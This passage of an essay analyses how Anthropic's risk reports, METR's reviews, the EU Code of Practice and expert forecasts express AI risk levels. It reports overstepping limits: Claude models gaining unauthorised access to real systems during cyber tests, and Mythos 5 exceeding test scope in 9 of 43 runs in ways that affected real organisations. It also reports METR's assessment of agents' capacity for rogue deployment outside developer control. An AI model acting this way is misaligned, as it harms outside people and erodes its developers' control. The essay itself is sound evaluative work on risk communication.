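
The August report also rated automated research "low". The blog post says this rating "stays" at low, but in February it was "very low". The sabotage category, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, rose from "very low" to "low" as well. (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend.)

None of these ratings covers cybercrime, so a "low" rating does not apply to everything Anthropic's models might do. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 dropped the earlier policy's references to cyber operations and to nuclear and radiological weapons without explaining why.

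### What "very low" stands for

The February report's summary doesn't translate its ratings into probabilities or losses, and the policy doesn't prescribe a scale for them. It is also unclear whether "very low" describes the chance of a catastrophe or the expected loss. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 10 million people is very unlikely, but the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year.

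The report comes closest to a calculation when it explains why sabotage matters. Suppose sabotage by AI models raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half. If the original likelihood is p and the loss is L, the extra expected loss is

1.5pL − pL = 0.5pL,

or half the expected loss from the catastrophe itself. This is a sound way to compare sabotage with the other threats, but the report gives no value for p.

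Anthropic's own documents have used risk levels inconsistently. The February summary rates three threats "very low" and one "low", then says that the risks are "low" for all four. In June the company corrected the summary of a system card, the document it publishes with a new model. According to the card's list of changes, the summary had given the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section said "very low". In its April assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader who compared only the levels would have missed that increase, because the level had not changed.

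### From "very low" to "low"

The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the eight claims on which the August misalignment rating is based. These claims concern several different quantities.

| Claim, in simpler words | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly | Capability |
| Known misalignment has a low expected harm | Expected loss |
| Severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour and has escaped notice is very unlikely | Likelihood |
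| Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations has a low expected harm | Expected loss |
| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind limited to some situations | Safeguards |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from unnoticed, widespread misalignment | Safeguards |
| The list of threats is complete enough | Quality of the analysis |
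| The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Overall risk |

Four arguments support the third claim. They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each concludes only that this kind of misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether they together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose the odds start at even and each independent argument divides them by four. Four independent arguments would reduce the odds to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4 per cent. If all four had the same weakness and so counted as only one argument, the odds would be 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent.

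Anthropic later said in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the change in the overall rating from "very low" to "low" reflects "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The August report still called severe, widespread misalignment very unlikely. Anthropic had raised the level mainly because it was less confident in its assessment, so the rating combined confidence with likelihood, two things the IPCC spent years trying to separate.

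There is a good defence of this, because for very small risks, doubt about the argument can matter more than the argument's own estimate. Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 if the argument is sound, but the chance would be 1 in 100 if it is flawed. If q is the probability that the argument is sound, the overall chance is

q × 0.00001 + (1 − q) × 0.01.

| Probability that the argument is sound | Overall chance of catastrophe |
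|---|---|
| 99.9% | About 1 in 50,000 |
| 95% | About 1 in 2,000 |

The overall chance rises about 25-fold even though the argument's own estimate hasn't changed. A company that lost some trust in its argument but kept the old rating would understate the risk.

However, the two possible reasons for a higher rating call for different responses. If the models have become more dangerous, Anthropic should restrict them. If its evidence has become weaker, it should first improve its tests and bring in outsiders. Its board can't tell from a bare "low" which to do. The rating could also mislead people later, if better tests bring it back to "very low" without any change in the models. Axios (2026) reported in its headline that Anthropic "sees AI risks rising", which is fair by the calculation above, but many readers probably took it to mean that the models had become more dangerous.

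"Uncertainty" may also be too mild a word for what the incidents revealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These two faults are evidence about how the models behave. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, but the incidents showed that they could affect real organisations.

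Anthropic was right to raise the rating and to give its reason, but it should have put the reason beside the rating, as it did in February with "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new weapons. The August entry could have read: "Low, up from very low. We trust our evidence less, but we have not found that catastrophe is more likely."

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards and access. Fable 5 is for general release and has classifiers for dangerous subjects. According to the system card, it scores about the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't intervene, and about the same as an older model, Opus 4.8, where they do.

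Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same capability tier because they share an underlying model, but the risk of misuse by customers depends on who has access and how much misuse the safeguards stop. Suppose Fable 5 had 1,000 times as many users as Mythos 5, and the same share of each group tried to do harm. If Mythos 5 had no classifiers, Fable 5's classifiers would have to stop more than 99.9 per cent of harmful attempts for its total misuse risk to be lower. If Anthropic also vetted Mythos 5 users, making them a tenth as likely to try, Fable 5's classifiers would have to stop more than 99.99 per cent.

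Each overall rating in Anthropic's risk reports covers the whole company, so the two configurations don't get separate ones. A customer choosing between the configurations, or a regulator deciding which to inspect, would need a rating for each.

### What the test incidents reveal about the setting

The incidents behind the August change happened in tests, which can be riskier than ordinary use. Testers commonly switch off a model's cyber safeguards to measure its full ability, which is safe only if the test is properly isolated.

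Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

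The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, as was their normal practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

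A useful estimate of the likelihood that Claude will misbehave would have to specify the task, the access and the safeguards. Neither nine in 43 (21 per cent) nor four in 481 million (practically zero) is such an estimate. The first figure comes from a single hacking challenge with internet access and no cyber safeguards. The second includes huge numbers of transcripts in which the model had no internet connection or was doing something unrelated.

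The setting also explains only part of what happened. The model in the British test could have stayed within its instructions, as it apparently did in the other 34 runs. Better isolation would have prevented the harm, but the model would still have had a tendency to exceed its instructions, and that tendency might appear again where nobody expects it.

### METR's reviews

Since Anthropic writes its own risk reports, the ratings are more credible if outsiders check them. In May 2026 METR published a review of the February report's section on automated research. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating.

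Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, too coarse a choice of answers and poor framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic criticism was that the report overlooked how dangerous AI could be if it substantially sped up research before it could fully automate it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a whole field. METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the likelihood but disagreed about the quality of the evidence in the report, and a single rating can't show both. METR also reviewed a revised version of the section and still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

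By August the evidence on automated research had become harder to interpret. Benzinga (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident in that estimate than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

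Doubling is also important in Anthropic's formal threshold, though there it refers to AI progress as a whole. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Twice that rate means two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81. In July Anthropic clarified that a model wouldn't cross this threshold if AI tools had greatly accelerated research but progress overall was steady or slowing, for example because something else was holding it back. The same model could therefore be above the threshold in a year when chips were plentiful and below it in a year of shortages. (Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.)

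METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high, but a reader who saw only "low" would miss the warning.

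METR's independence has varied between reviews. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August section on misalignment for METR, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the November review, METR had much more access to private data, and it could say whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

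METR has also tried describing risk without assigning a single level. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which a model runs without its developer's permission. It found that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. This is more useful to a security manager than a rating of "low", because it identifies the ability that needs watching, which is making a rogue deployment robust. METR expected that ability to increase substantially within months.

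### The European Union's risk tiers

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who follow its safety chapter must define "systemic risk tiers" for four kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, and may also include a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above what the model can do now.

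A European "risk tier" can therefore be a capability tier with a misleading name, like the ones OpenAI published in 2026. But the Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express this estimate as a word, a cell in a risk matrix, or ranges of probability and damage. Only the ranges would let a regulator compare two companies that both call their risk "moderate". Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the information the Code expects in its own safety reports.

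### Estimating AI risk in numbers

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and security to estimate the annual probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000.

| Situation | Median expert estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
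| The same ability, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows have the same capability but very different risks. A government can also use the numbers in a cost-loss calculation. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent adds at least 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards would prevent at least 1,100 of them. The government could compare that benefit with the cost of screening DNA orders, which it couldn't do if the risks were given only as "low" and "very low".

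But these are opinions about an event so rare that it could take decades to find out whether 0.3 per cent was a good estimate. The experts were also wrong about when AI would reach the virologists' standard, which is easier to check. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already reached it in 2025. Their estimate of what would follow may be no better. A model's success in a written test also doesn't mean that a novice using it could complete the laboratory work.

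In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the research group SaferAI built nine models of cyberattacks and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts, and AI models standing in for experts, used test scores to estimate these quantities, and simulations combined the estimates into ranges.

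This method makes its assumptions easy to find and correct. If attacks succeed half as often as the experts guessed, an analyst can change that one number and recalculate the risk. However, multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by as much as a factor of 81 (3⁴). The errors will often partly cancel out, but experts who share an assumption may all be wrong in the same direction. Cybercrime produces enough incidents each year to test some of the estimates, but there are almost no past cases of sabotage by AI models to test estimates of that risk.
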